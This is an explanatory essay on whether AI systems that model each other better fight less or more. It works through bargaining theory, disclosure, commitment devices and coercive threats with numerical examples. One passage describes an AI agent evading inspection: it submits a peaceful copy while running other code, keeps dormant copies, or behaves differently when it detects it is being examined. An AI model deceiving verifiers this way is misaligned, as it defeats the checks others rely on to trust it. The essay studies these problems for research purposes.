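# Does better modeling of other agents reduce or increase costly conflict among AI systems?

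## Why rational agents fight, and what it means to model another agent

Costly conflict is an outcome that every party to a dispute likes less than some other outcome they could have reached together. For example, when two firms go to court over a debt, both would have done better, whoever wins, to settle for the sum the court awards and save the lawyers' fees. A common explanation for such conflict is that the parties misjudge each other. If that is the main cause, AI systems that predict one another accurately should fight less than people do. But understanding an opponent accurately also helps an agent threaten it or time an attack, so researchers disagree about whether better modeling would make conflict among AI systems more or less frequent. Modeling here means forming beliefs about another agent's strength, values, commitments or future, and using them to predict its actions.

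The question is already practical. Agents built on large language models are entering procurement and contracting, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), and bargainers there typically have private information, meaning facts about their own strength, costs or values that the other side lacks. AI systems may later bargain over larger stakes. The forum post *A high-level model of AI bargaining* uses "bargaining" in the economist Thomas Schelling's broad sense of any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, and its examples range from algorithmic trading and litigation to diplomacy between national AI projects.

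The definition of costly conflict comes from *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), a series of posts from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies catastrophic conflict involving AI. The definition depends on the parties' own preferences, so a war between two AI systems that ruined everyone else would not count if one of them preferred it to every possible settlement. It also ignores scale, so it covers a slightly wasteful negotiation as well as a nuclear exchange. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) uses "conflict" in much the same way and includes cases where nobody attacks anybody, such as fishing fleets that empty a shared lake.

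### The puzzle

Both sides lose something in a war, and both know this before it starts. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they don't make a deal instead. Even if one side expected to gain from fighting, that doesn't explain the war, because a settlement could have given that side the same expected gain and left the opponent better off than war would.

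Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A takes the whole prize with probability 0.6, and fighting costs each of them 10. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 50, and B prefers any that gives it more than 30, which leaves A less than 70. Both therefore prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70 to war, and these divisions form the bargaining range. In general, if the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability p, and the two sides' costs are a and b, the range runs from p − a to p + b.

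The range is a + b wide, which is the value that fighting would destroy. It exists even when one side is much stronger. If A would win nine times in ten, the range moves up to between 80 and 100. B gets a bad deal, but both sides still prefer it to war.

Fearon needed three assumptions for this. There has to be some true probability that A would win, even if the parties' estimates of it differ. The parties must not enjoy gambling for its own sake. The prize also has to be divisible, but side payments and lotteries can divide almost anything (Fearon's example is Mafia families that allocated construction contracts by lot).

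The assumption about tastes may be the least reliable one for AI systems, whose preferences come from training. Suppose A is spiteful and counts every unit that B ends up with as a loss of half a unit to itself. Its minimum demand rises from 50 to about 57, which eliminates a third of the bargaining range.

### Three causes of costly conflict

If a range of acceptable deals nearly always exists, then when agents fight, something must have stopped them from finding a deal or keeping to it. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a post in the series, Clifton sorts the possible obstacles into three causes. Clifton argues that, apart from a few implausible edge cases, the list is complete for agents that maximize expected utility, meaning they choose the action with the best probability-weighted result by their own preferences.

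*Private information.* A country thinks its neighbor will probably give up a border province without much of a fight, demands the province, and turns out to be wrong. The neighbor could have said beforehand that it would resist, but a neighbor that didn't intend to resist would have said the same thing.

Rational agents can fight because they cannot commit, meaning they cannot bind their own future actions in a way that others can see and believe. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff around, neither can believably promise not to. They have no false beliefs about each other, and understanding the other better would not help either of them. Expected shifts in power can create the same problem when the side that is getting stronger cannot commit to staying moderate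 later.

*Miscoordination.* The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) gives each driver a payoff of 1 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Chicken has two equilibria in which neither driver chooses at random. In each, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, but nothing in the game determines which driver swerves. With these payoffs, a driver who thinks the other is more likely than not to swerve does best to go straight. If both drivers think so, they crash, even though each made the best choice given their beliefs.

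For AI systems, Clifton's main worry under this heading is incompatible commitments. In the example with the prize of 100, suppose A commits to accepting nothing below 65, and B, unaware of this, commits to accepting nothing below 40. Each would rather meet the other's demand than fight if it had made no commitment of its own. But the two demands add up to 105, more than the prize, so A and B go to war.

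Fearon's list omits miscoordination because he assumed that parties will find a good equilibrium when there is one. His third cause was indivisible stakes, which he found less convincing than the other two. The AI Safety Book's textbook page *Conflict* follows him in listing indivisibility, alongside power shifts and information problems. Clifton splits indivisibility into two cases. In the first, a lottery or payment could satisfy both sides. Two countries could draw lots for a holy site, for example, but the loser would have no reason to honor the result, which is a commitment problem. In the second, no lottery or payment could satisfy both sides, so there is no outcome that both prefer to fighting, and the war does not meet the definition of costly conflict. Clifton's list is better suited to the question of modeling because it includes miscoordination, where a forecast of the other side's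 commitments matters most.

Intelligence alone does not remove these obstacles. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* uses the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to a nuclear war that both governments would have considered a catastrophe. The paper argues that even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had both been superintelligent, they would have had no guarantee of avoiding war.

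### What there is to know about an opponent

Part of modeling another agent is what psychologists call theory of mind. *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (Premack and Woodruff, 1978) defines an individual as having a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. The usual test for children is a story about two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to her own box, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who answers "in the basket" has distinguished where Sally believes the marble is from where it actually is.

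Agents can also predict each other without reasoning about beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues count a strategy as showing "understanding" if evolution or training has adapted it to the behavior of others, whether or not the agent reasons this way. Accurate beliefs also do not guarantee sensible conduct. In *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney (2026) scores social reasoning by the accuracy of the resulting beliefs, not by behavior, arguing that people who have read a situation correctly often act against their own reading out of emotion or habit.

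"Better modeling" can therefore mean several things that are easily confused. An agent may learn how strong its opponent is, meaning how likely the opponent is to win and at what cost. With this knowledge, the agent can locate the bargaining range.

Learning what an opponent values can help an agent cooperate with it or coerce it. Dafoe and colleagues describe two researchers choosing a project. One is happy with either project as long as they work together, while the other much prefers project C. If the flexible researcher doesn't know this, the two may end up on separate projects, which is worse for both. A little knowledge of preferences prevents this. Dafoe and colleagues also note that understanding a target's weaknesses is an advantage in coercion, which they define as getting something from another actor through threats or force. An agent that knows what its opponent cares about can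 better judge what to offer and what to threaten.

Knowing another agent's commitments has a different effect. In the game of Chicken, it prevents a crash but also determines which driver gets the lower payoff. A driver who can see that the other has locked the steering wheel will swerve, but will go straight if the other is known to always swerve. In the second case, the predictable driver gets 0.5, whereas two cautious drivers would have got 1 each.

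Modeling another agent can also include predicting its future strength. A forecast that B will be much stronger in ten years may give A a reason to attack before then, even though it doesn't help A predict who would win today.

These kinds of knowledge sometimes come together. Clifton considers an agent whose strength depends on a secret military technology. The agent would often want to prove its strength if it could keep the technology hidden. But if the proof reveals the technology, the opponent learns both that it should not fight the agent and how to beat it.

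### Who knows it, and who knows that they know

The effect of knowledge also depends on who has it. In Fearon's simplest model, A makes a demand and B can only accept it or fight. If A knows exactly the least B would accept, it demands everything else. With the numbers above, A gets 70 and B gets 30. They avoid war, but B expected to get 30 from fighting anyway, so A gets the whole saving from peace. B therefore has some reason to want A to know less, even at some risk of war.

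One-sided knowledge may be normal among AI systems of unequal ability. An agent that finds a flaw in its counterpart can build its whole negotiating strategy around it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which analyzes AI agents that deal with each other across organizations, points out that the stronger agent is better placed to do this.

Even when both sides know a fact, it matters whether they know that they both know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which each student knows that the instructor will be late but may think that nobody else does. When one student says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

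The difference can decide whether a dispute leads to war. Suppose A's spies have discovered that B is weaker than it pretends, and B does not know that they have. A makes a harsh demand. B thinks A still believes it is strong, so it takes the demand for a bluff and refuses, expecting A to back down. A does not back down. If B had known what A knew, it would have had little reason to hold out.

More shared knowledge can make cooperation harder, as a well-known example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows. In any single round of this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose two players will meet for exactly ten rounds. In the last round, neither has future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same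 reasoning applies to each earlier round. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the argument reaches the first round only if the players' knowledge of the game's length is nested ("I know that you know that I know") to at least as many levels as there are rounds. With fewer levels, the players may continue to cooperate, to their mutual benefit.

Deeper reasoning about others also has mixed results in negotiation. Gurney cites simulations by de Weerd and colleagues in which agents that reasoned about what others thought they were thinking did better in unpredictable negotiations and worse in simple ones.

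### Three positions

The optimistic view is that wars require some disagreement about who would win, so AI systems that are better than humans at making the likely winner common knowledge will fight less. A commenter makes this argument under the forum question *Can you give some examples of where human cooperation is mainly being stopped by difficulty with bargaining?* The pessimistic view, which starts from the observation about coercion in Dafoe and colleagues, is that agents with accurate models of each other will make more threats, choose them better and sometimes carry them out. Dafoe and colleagues themselves expect broad gains in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. A third view is that better modeling can reduce or increase conflict, depending on who learns what and who knows about it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) supports this view with a formal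 result that in some games a defender does worse with a well-informed AI that can report to it in private than with no AI at all.

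## The case that better modeling prevents conflict

The optimistic view starts from the premise that fighting is wasteful. In a forum debate about whether advanced AI systems would go to war with each other, one participant argued that war happens only because two sides disagree about who would win, so at least one of them has a false belief that harms it. Sufficiently rational agents, on this argument, would agree on a forecast of the war and divide the resources in proportion to each side's chance of winning, without fighting. In the previous section's example, where A would win with probability 0.6, A would take 60 of the prize of 100 and B would take 40. Both do better than in a war, which is worth 50 to A and 30 to B.

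Game theory supports part of this case. Fearon relies on the economist John Harsanyi's principle that two rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should assign it the same probability. If so, rational agents can disagree about who would win a conflict only because each knows something the other doesn't, and they could end the disagreement by sharing what they know.

Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, so the two estimates added up to far more than 100%. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own untested army had improved over the previous decade. Russia refused real concessions over Korea and Manchuria, largely because its leaders believed Japan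 would not dare to attack.

Another participant in the forum debate replied that agents share information truthfully only when they have no reason to do otherwise, and an agent that might have to fight has a reason to exaggerate its strength. The optimist suggested that the two sides could fight over 1% of the resources, or simulate the war, after binding themselves to accept the result. The critic suspected that agents who know too little about each other to bargain may also know too little to agree on such a procedure. The optimist also said that "sufficiently rational" was a high bar that included the ability to make binding commitments. This weakens the claim considerably, because it then covers only agents that have already overcome one of the main causes of war.

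### Agreeing on the odds and fighting anyway

The forum argument also has a gap that neither participant pointed out. Two sides can agree exactly on who would win and still go to war, because one side may not know how much the other wants to avoid fighting.

Suppose B is either resolute, so that a war costs it 10 as before, or weak, so that a war costs it 30. A's chance of winning is 0.6 either way. War is still worth 30 to a resolute B, but only 40 − 30 = 10 to a weak one. A makes a single demand, and B accepts unless it would do better by fighting.

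Only two demands make sense for A, 70 and 90. If A demands 70, B keeps 30, and both types of B accept. If A demands 90, B keeps 10. A weak B accepts this, but a resolute B fights, and A gets its war payoff of 50. A gains nothing by demanding 80 instead of 90, because a resolute B would still fight and a weak B would have given up 90.

If B is weak with probability q, demanding 90 gives A an average of 90q + 50(1 − q), or 50 + 40q. This is more than the safe 70 when q is above 0.5. If A thinks B is weak with probability 0.6, it expects 74 from the larger demand and makes it. B turns out to be resolute 40% of the time, and then they fight. This is the risk-return trade-off, the choice between a modest demand that B will surely accept and a larger one that may start a war. A can end up at war without having made a mistake, since its probabilities were right and it would make the same demand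 again.

If A can tell which type it faces, it demands 90 from a weak B and 70 from a resolute one, and the risk of war falls from 40% to zero. This is the strongest form of the optimistic position, because A needs to know only one more fact about B.

But A again takes the whole gain. Each war destroyed 20, and war occurred 40% of the time, so the average loss was 8. Knowing B's type raises A's expected payoff by 8, from 74 to 82. A weak B gets 10 and a resolute B gets 30 whether or not A knows its type.

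In general, A gambles when q is greater than (r + a)/(w + a), where a is A's own cost of fighting, r is a resolute B's cost and w is a weak B's cost. Here that threshold is 20/40, or 0.5. The probability of victory does not appear in the formula, so a better forecast of who would win would not change A's decision. A's own cost does matter. If fighting cost A 50, it would gamble only when q was above 0.75, so at 0.6 it would make the safe demand. Fearon shows that the problem also arises with more than two types of B. If A is unsure of B's costs and A's own costs are not too large, A's best demand carries some risk of war under very broad conditions.

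Learning B's type does not always prevent a war, because A might not have gambled without that information. At q = 0.4, A would demand 70 from every B, and there would be no war. If A knew B's type, it would take another 20 from each weak B, so a weak B has a reason to hide its type.

### Why B cannot just tell A

A would learn nothing by asking B how costly it would find a war. A weak B keeps 30 instead of 10 if A believes it is resolute, so both types would give the same answer. Fearon proves a general version of this, in which B can make any announcement it likes before A's demand, and the announcement itself doesn't change either side's payoffs. As long as A does not choose its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as it would be without announcements.

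He finds the same problem in July 1914, when Germany was backing Austria's plan to crush Serbia. On July 18, the German secretary of state, Jagow, predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. Russia meant it, but the warning had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to say this whether or not it would fight.

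German Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg also concealed how strongly Germany supported Austria, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. For the same reason, he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Fearon thinks this may be why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until July 29, by which time backing down had become much harder.

A claim is more believable if making it requires a sacrifice or risk that a weaker side would be unwilling to accept. So states mobilize troops, sign alliances or stake their leaders' reputations on a threat. But a signal of resolve often works because it creates a real risk of war, which a resolute state fears less than a weak one. Sometimes the war itself is the signal. A rising state may pick a fight to show that others have underestimated it, and a small nation may fight a losing war so that others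 will think it hard to subdue. If opponents could observe strength and resolve directly, nobody would need to fight such wars. This is a better argument for modeling than the forum version, because it doesn't assume that agents tell each other the truth.

### Unknown costs and unknown strength

*Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) examines whether a better negotiating procedure than a single demand could prevent war without anyone learning more about the opponent. It considers every possible procedure in which either side can always reject a settlement and fight, including rounds of offers, mediation and arbitration.

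Their method uses the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, there is a simpler game with the same outcome, in which each side just reports its private information and does best by reporting truthfully. So if no simple game of this kind always ends in peace, no bargaining game does.

When the two sides are unsure only of each other's costs of fighting, they can avoid war entirely. An arbitrator can propose the forum optimist's division, which splits the prize according to the known odds of winning, 60 to A and 40 to B. Since fighting costs something, both sides will prefer this to war whatever their costs are.

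Arbitration works only because the settlement ignores what B knows about itself. Fey and Ramsay prove that if a procedure always avoids war, every type of B must expect the same settlement from it. If a resolute B got more, a weak B would imitate it, since doing so would carry no risk of war. A resolute side can therefore get a better deal than a weak one only if the procedure sometimes ends in war. A might also refuse arbitration, because in the example it expects 74 from making its own demand and would get 60 from the arbitrator.

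Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with. Suppose A and B are each strong or weak with equal probability, and each knows only its own type. Equally matched sides each win half the time, and a strong side beats a weak one 80% of the time. The winner gets a prize of 100, and each side loses 10 by fighting. A strong side is equally likely to face either type, so it expects to win 65% of its wars. Its expected payoff from war is 65 − 10 = 55.

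A peaceful procedure must therefore give a strong A and a strong B at least 55 each. It can't give weak types less, because they would claim to be strong. Each side must then get at least 55 in every case, which takes 110, but the prize is only 100, so no procedure can guarantee peace. One could if the two sides' costs of fighting added up to at least 30. Fey and Ramsay note that a third party could also close the gap with a subsidy, which here would have to be at least 10.

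The two kinds of uncertainty differ because B's cost of fighting affects only B's payoff from war, while B's strength also affects A's. If A and B are both strong, each thinks the other is probably weaker, so together they expect to win more than the whole prize. Fey and Ramsay's historical example is the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight, but they did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. AI systems with no record of fighting each other would probably also be unsure of each other's strength, so the harder case seems more relevant to them.

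The impossibility result assumes that a weak side can pass itself off as strong, so it would not apply if each side could check the other's claims. The optimistic case for AI depends on such checks, because software may be able to prove things about itself that a government cannot.

### Proof instead of talk

Verifiable disclosure means revealing a fact about oneself in a form that the other side can check. In separate 1981 papers, Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman showed that merely having this option can lead parties to reveal all their private information. Economists call this argument unraveling.

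Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a seller with a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows how many there are and can't lie about it, but doesn't have to give the exact number. If the seller says nothing, buyers assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and got a better price. If the seller says "at least six," they assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers always believe the worst that the statement allows, so the seller does best to give the exact number.

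This reasoning also applies to an agent that can prove how costly it would find a war, assuming for now that it gets a better deal whenever its opponent thinks it more resolute. Its cost may be 10, 20 or 30. An agent with a cost of 10 proves it. The opponent now knows that a silent agent has a cost of 20 or 30, so an agent with a cost of 20 does better to prove its cost too. Only the weakest type, with a cost of 30, is left, so its silence reveals its cost.

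Grossman's argument requires that disclosure has almost no downside, that others can check what is disclosed, and that nobody can lie. It also fails if the opponent isn't sure that the agent has any proof to offer. This could easily happen with AI systems. If an agent can't extract evidence about its own willingness to fight, its silence is poor evidence that it is weak.

The argument also requires that a resolute agent gain by proving its resolve, which is false in the example with the prize of 100. If a resolute B proves its type, A demands 70 and B keeps 30. If B stays silent, A demands 90 and B fights a war that is worth 30 to it. B gets 30 whether or not it prevents the war, so it would stay silent if proving its type reduced its payoff even slightly.

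*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies situations of this kind, in which the side that receives the information can adjust its offer to take all the benefit. Its main application is a monopolist who sets a price after the buyer has had a chance to prove how much it values the good. B is in much the same position, except that it is buying peace rather than selling a good. Ali and colleagues show that unraveling is only one of many possible equilibria in these situations. There are also equilibria in which the informed side reveals nothing or only part of what it knows.

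Partial disclosure can be very good for B. Suppose the weak types differ slightly from one another, and B can prove that it belongs to a group containing every resolute type and just under two-thirds of the weak ones. Out of 100 possible Bs, 40 are resolute and 60 are weak, so the group has 40 resolute members and almost 40 weak ones. After seeing the proof, A thinks the probability that B is weak is just below 0.5 and makes the safe demand of 70, which everyone in the group accepts. A demands 90 from the 20 or so weak Bs that can't offer the proof, and they accept too.

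There is no war, just as when A knew B's exact type, but now B gets nearly all of the gain. A expects about 74, as it did when gambling, while almost 40 of the 100 Bs keep 30 instead of 10. So A can avoid war without a complete model of B, and B has good reason to provide an incomplete one. But Ali and colleagues' result also allows an equilibrium in which B reveals nothing, even though it could prove things about itself, and A goes on gambling.

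### Disclosure with conditions attached

B may also stay silent to protect a secret, like the agent with the hidden military technology in the previous section. Japan could not have shown Russia how it planned to win in 1904 without making the plan less likely to work. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) models this problem. Country 1 offers to divide a territory, and Country 2 accepts or goes to war. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would gain from attacking the right place but lose more from attacking the wrong one, so it attacks neither while it doesn't know which is weak.

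Country 2 could let inspectors in to see that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also find its weak point. If Country 1 starts out fairly confident that Country 2 is weak, it makes a harsh offer, and Country 2, if it is strong, keeps the inspectors out and fights. Unraveling fails even though Country 2 could have proved everything.

Their solution is to disclose private information only to an opponent that has bound itself not to misuse it. Each player submits a device, which can be thought of as a program that reads the other players' devices and then determines what its owner will do and who will receive its owner's private information. If every player submits its agreed device, the players reveal everything to each other and carry out the agreed settlement. If one player submits something else, the others tell that player nothing and punish it.

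Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure while the others were punishing it. Efficient outcomes that meet this condition are included, and they waste nothing on fighting. An earlier theorem by the economist Françoise Forges covered devices that could not verify private information, so it had to exclude any settlement in which a player would gain by lying. The same requirement, that no player gain by lying, makes peace impossible in Fey and Ramsay's harder case. Di Giovanni and Clifton can drop it because, in their model, a player can conceal its type but cannot fake another.

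The assumptions are strong. Every player must be able to prove its exact type, see the others' devices and bind its own future conduct. They also need the same starting beliefs about how likely each type is, and a source of random numbers they can all observe. Di Giovanni and Clifton describe the result as an idealized standard and say that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time could meet it.

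The theorem also shows only that peace is possible. Wasteful outcomes can satisfy its condition too, and when several settlements are efficient, the players still have to choose the same one. In the basic version, a device cooperates only with the exact devices it was written to recognize, so two agents that both want peace could punish each other because their developers wrote the devices differently. Di Giovanni and Clifton reduce this problem with programs that read each other's code and respond to what the other program would do. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that agents may still implement their commitments in incompatible ways. Di Giovanni and Clifton share the second concern. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, and separately trained agents may not be able to read each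 other's commitments without help from their developers.

### Is the copy genuine?

Handing over source code may also reveal the secrets that the agent wanted to protect. Clifton suggests that agents could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the agents need to reach a bargain. A copy of Country 1 could learn the strength of Country 2's army and the location of its weak point, but report only the strength.

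Di Giovanni and Clifton describe a secure box for this purpose. The copies inside can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. If a copy tries to send out something that the other agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. The agents would not need a mediator, although they would have to trust the box. Cryptography might help build such a box. For example, secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their private data without showing each other the data, though it does not by itself guarantee that the data are true.

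However, an agent could put a peaceful copy in the box and run different code outside it. Di Giovanni and Clifton acknowledge that an agent must show that the code it shares governs its behavior, but they don't solve this problem. Read access to the machine that the agent communicates from would provide some evidence, but the agent might have other copies elsewhere, including dormant ones set to start on a certain date. A copy might also realize that it was being inspected and adjust its behavior, which could mislead an inspector who couldn't read its preferences directly from its code. More capable agents would probably be better at both detecting and making fakes, and it is hard to say which ability would improve faster.

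A newly built agent is easier to check than an existing one, because an AI system can watch another build it in a closed test environment and see what goes into it. Clifton mentions the "value handshake", in which two AI systems build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. The original systems would still have to give up their power to the successor, and each would prefer the other to go first.

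Agents may also lack the time to build such successors. Clifton considers several competing AI systems that are opaque to one another early in a period of rapid progress. If transparent successors are slow and difficult to design, a system that stops to build one may fall dangerously far behind. Each system might then delay becoming transparent, even if all of them would be safer once they had done it.

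Early AI systems may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can redesign themselves or examine another system's inner workings, since starting a conflict may take less ability. If so, Clifton argues, they may be little better than humans at solving problems of information and commitment during that time. He adds that gradual progress might not reduce conflict gradually. Perfect disclosure and commitment could eliminate these problems even if a small improvement in either made the losses worse.

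The last obstacle could remain no matter how capable the systems become. Clifton imagines far-future civilizations of AI systems whose willingness to fight depends on too many things to describe briefly. To predict what such a civilization would do, a rival might have to run resource-intensive simulations of it in many hypothetical situations. The rival might also be unable to verify the information it used in those simulations.

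## The case that better modeling makes conflict worse: threats aimed at what a target values

If two AI systems let each other read their code, each can learn how hard the other would fight, which helps them avoid a war. Each can also learn what the other would most hate to lose. That knowledge helps an agent make a coercive threat, which is a promise to do harm unless a demand is met. Pessimists worry that some targets will refuse, and that the threateners will then destroy things that a less informed opponent would have left alone.

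In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling explains why coercion requires different knowledge from fighting. An army taking a hill by force needs to know how strong the defenders are, but not what they care about. A coercer tries to change the other side's choices, so it "needs to know what an adversary treasures and what scares him."

In the earlier example of A and B, each side lost 10 as a side effect of fighting a war. A threatener instead chooses what the target would lose, looking for whatever would hurt the target most and itself least. A better model of the target can therefore increase the damage when bargaining fails.

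### What a threat needs

A threat works if the target would rather meet the demand than suffer the harm, the threatener can inflict the harm at little loss to itself, and the target believes the threat will be carried out. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when extortion is feasible, gives a simple example. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. Paying would cost Bob a tenth of what he would lose if she pressed it, and Alice is risking $500 to gain $1,000.

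Knowing what the target values tells the threatener which harm to threaten, and usually makes the threat easier to carry out. The threatener can then threaten a single thing, rather than threatening a great deal of destruction to be sure of including something that matters to the target. Destruction often takes little effort in any case. A blog post, Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power*, quotes Schelling's observation that anyone with a box of matches can burn down in an hour a house that took years of labor to build.

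Making the target believe the threat is harder. Once the target has refused, the threatener loses something by carrying out the threat and no longer gets what it wanted. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, treats this as the threatener's main problem. In his game, the target resists or complies, and the threatener then accepts the result or punishes. Ellsberg lists four ways to make the punishment plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it would forfeit by backing down, make the target unsure which choice would be rational for the threatener, or seem irrational.

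Knowing the target's values doesn't solve this problem, but it helps if the target has a good model of the threatener. An AI system that could prove it had bound itself to a peace treaty could probably also prove that it had bound itself to punish a refusal. Clifton uses this example to show how a small improvement in the ability to commit could increase losses, because it could embolden agents to commit to threats more often.

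### One valued asset among ten

Suppose a target has ten assets. One is worth 100 to it and the other nine are worth 1 each. A threatener demands 20 and has visibly bound itself to destroy a particular asset if the target refuses. The threatener would lose 5 by carrying out the threat. The target will give up 20 to save the asset worth 100, but not to save any of the others.

A threatener that can't tell the assets apart has to choose one at random. One time in ten it chooses the valuable one and gets 20. Nine times in ten the target refuses, and the threatener loses 5 by destroying something nearly worthless. On average it loses 2.5 (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5), so it makes no threat.

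If the threatener knows which asset is valuable, it threatens that one. Suppose also that one target in ten refuses every threat. The threatener still gains 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 5 = 17.5 on average, so it goes ahead. Each refusal destroys an asset worth 100, and the threatener loses 5. The expected combined loss is therefore 0.1 × (100 + 5) = 10.5, up from zero when the threatener knew less.

A rough model of the target is enough to cause this. If the threatener identifies the valuable asset with probability k, and one target in ten still refuses every demand, the threatener's average gain is 22.5k − 5. Threats therefore become worthwhile for the threatener when k passes about 0.22. Expected destruction then jumps from zero to 7, and it rises to 10.5 as the threatener's guesses improve.

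Threats can also benefit the threatener when most targets refuse. The threatener loses only 5 when a threat fails, and it doesn't care about the 100 that the target loses. With full knowledge of the target's values, it would keep making threats until 80% of targets refused. If half of them refused, it would still gain 7.5 per threat on average, and expected destruction would be 52.5. So if only some targets adopt a policy of never giving in, they may greatly increase destruction without making threats unprofitable.

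### Paid threats and executed threats

When the target pays, 20 goes to the threatener and nothing is destroyed. The target has been robbed, but no other outcome would have been better for both sides, so a paid threat is not a costly conflict. An executed threat is a costly conflict, because both sides would have preferred that the target pay.

Threateners therefore have their own reasons to avoid targets that will refuse. Schelling (1980) points out that a failed threat hurts the threatener, and that a threat may fail because the threatener has misjudged what the target wants. Most people may dislike the threatened outcome, but the threatener may have picked one of the few who don't mind it. A better model of the target prevents such mistakes. If the threatener in the example can also tell which targets always refuse, it leaves them alone and threatens the other nine in ten.

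| What the threatener knows | Its average gain | Average loss to a target | Value destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Which asset the target values | 17.5 | 28 | 10.5 |
| Which asset it values, and whether it will refuse | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The destruction happens when the threatener knows what the target values but not how it will respond. This is a serious objection to the view that better modeling makes conflict worse, since an AI system that can learn a target's values might well be able to predict its response too.

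But if threateners leave known refusers alone, every target has a reason to become known for refusing, and threateners have a reason to become known for carrying out their threats even when targets refuse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. A threatener might leave alone a target that never pays, but the essay considers it just as plausible that the threatener verifiably commits to following through and the target, foreseeing this, pays. The essay finds no obvious solution and leaves open whether better mutual prediction favors the threatener or the target. If the target commits to refusing and the threatener commits to following through before either has seen the other's commitment, the threatener carries out its threat.

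A target may also refuse for good reasons and be unlucky. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a target that doesn't know whether the threatener is serious. Most threateners would lose by carrying out the threat, but some would gain, perhaps by earning a fearsome reputation. If the demand is 20 and the asset is worth 100, the target should pay only if it thinks the chance that the threatener is serious is above 20%. Suppose the chance is 15%. The target refuses, and 15% of the time it loses the asset, for an average loss of 15. If it could tell serious threateners from bluffers, it would pay only the serious ones and lose 3 on average, and nothing would be destroyed. In this case a better model prevents the conflict, but the target is the one that needs it.

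Knowledge of the target's values can also make an executed threat less destructive. Schelling considers a threatener that commits to a lottery in which refusal brings only some chance of punishment. In the example, a 21% chance of losing the valuable asset is enough to make most targets pay 20. If one target in ten still refuses, expected destruction falls from 10.5 to about 2.2. Without knowing the asset's worth to the target, a threatener couldn't set the probability this precisely. But even an informed threatener has little reason to use a lottery, because it saves only about 0.4 on average, while the target saves nearly 8.

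### Hostages, sieges and ransoms

Schelling's historical cases involve people who understood very well what their opponents treasured. He cites the military historian Lynn Montross's account of Genghis Khan, who at first exterminated the peoples he defeated. Genghis Khan later made captive women, children, and "aged fathers, favorite sons" march ahead of his army, so that anyone who resisted would kill them first. The captives had little military value, and the tactic worked only because the defenders loved them.

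In 1847, during the American war with Mexico, General Winfield Scott's forces shelled the city of Vera Cruz for two days. The foreign consuls asked for a truce so that women, children and neutrals could leave. Scott refused because he expected their suffering to push the city toward surrender. The Americans later took Mexico City with much less brutality, and Schelling thinks the Mexican government had understood from Vera Cruz what it stood to lose. If he is right, the damage to Vera Cruz helped make the threat against Mexico City believable. This gives a threatener a reason to carry out some threats even when it could avoid doing so.

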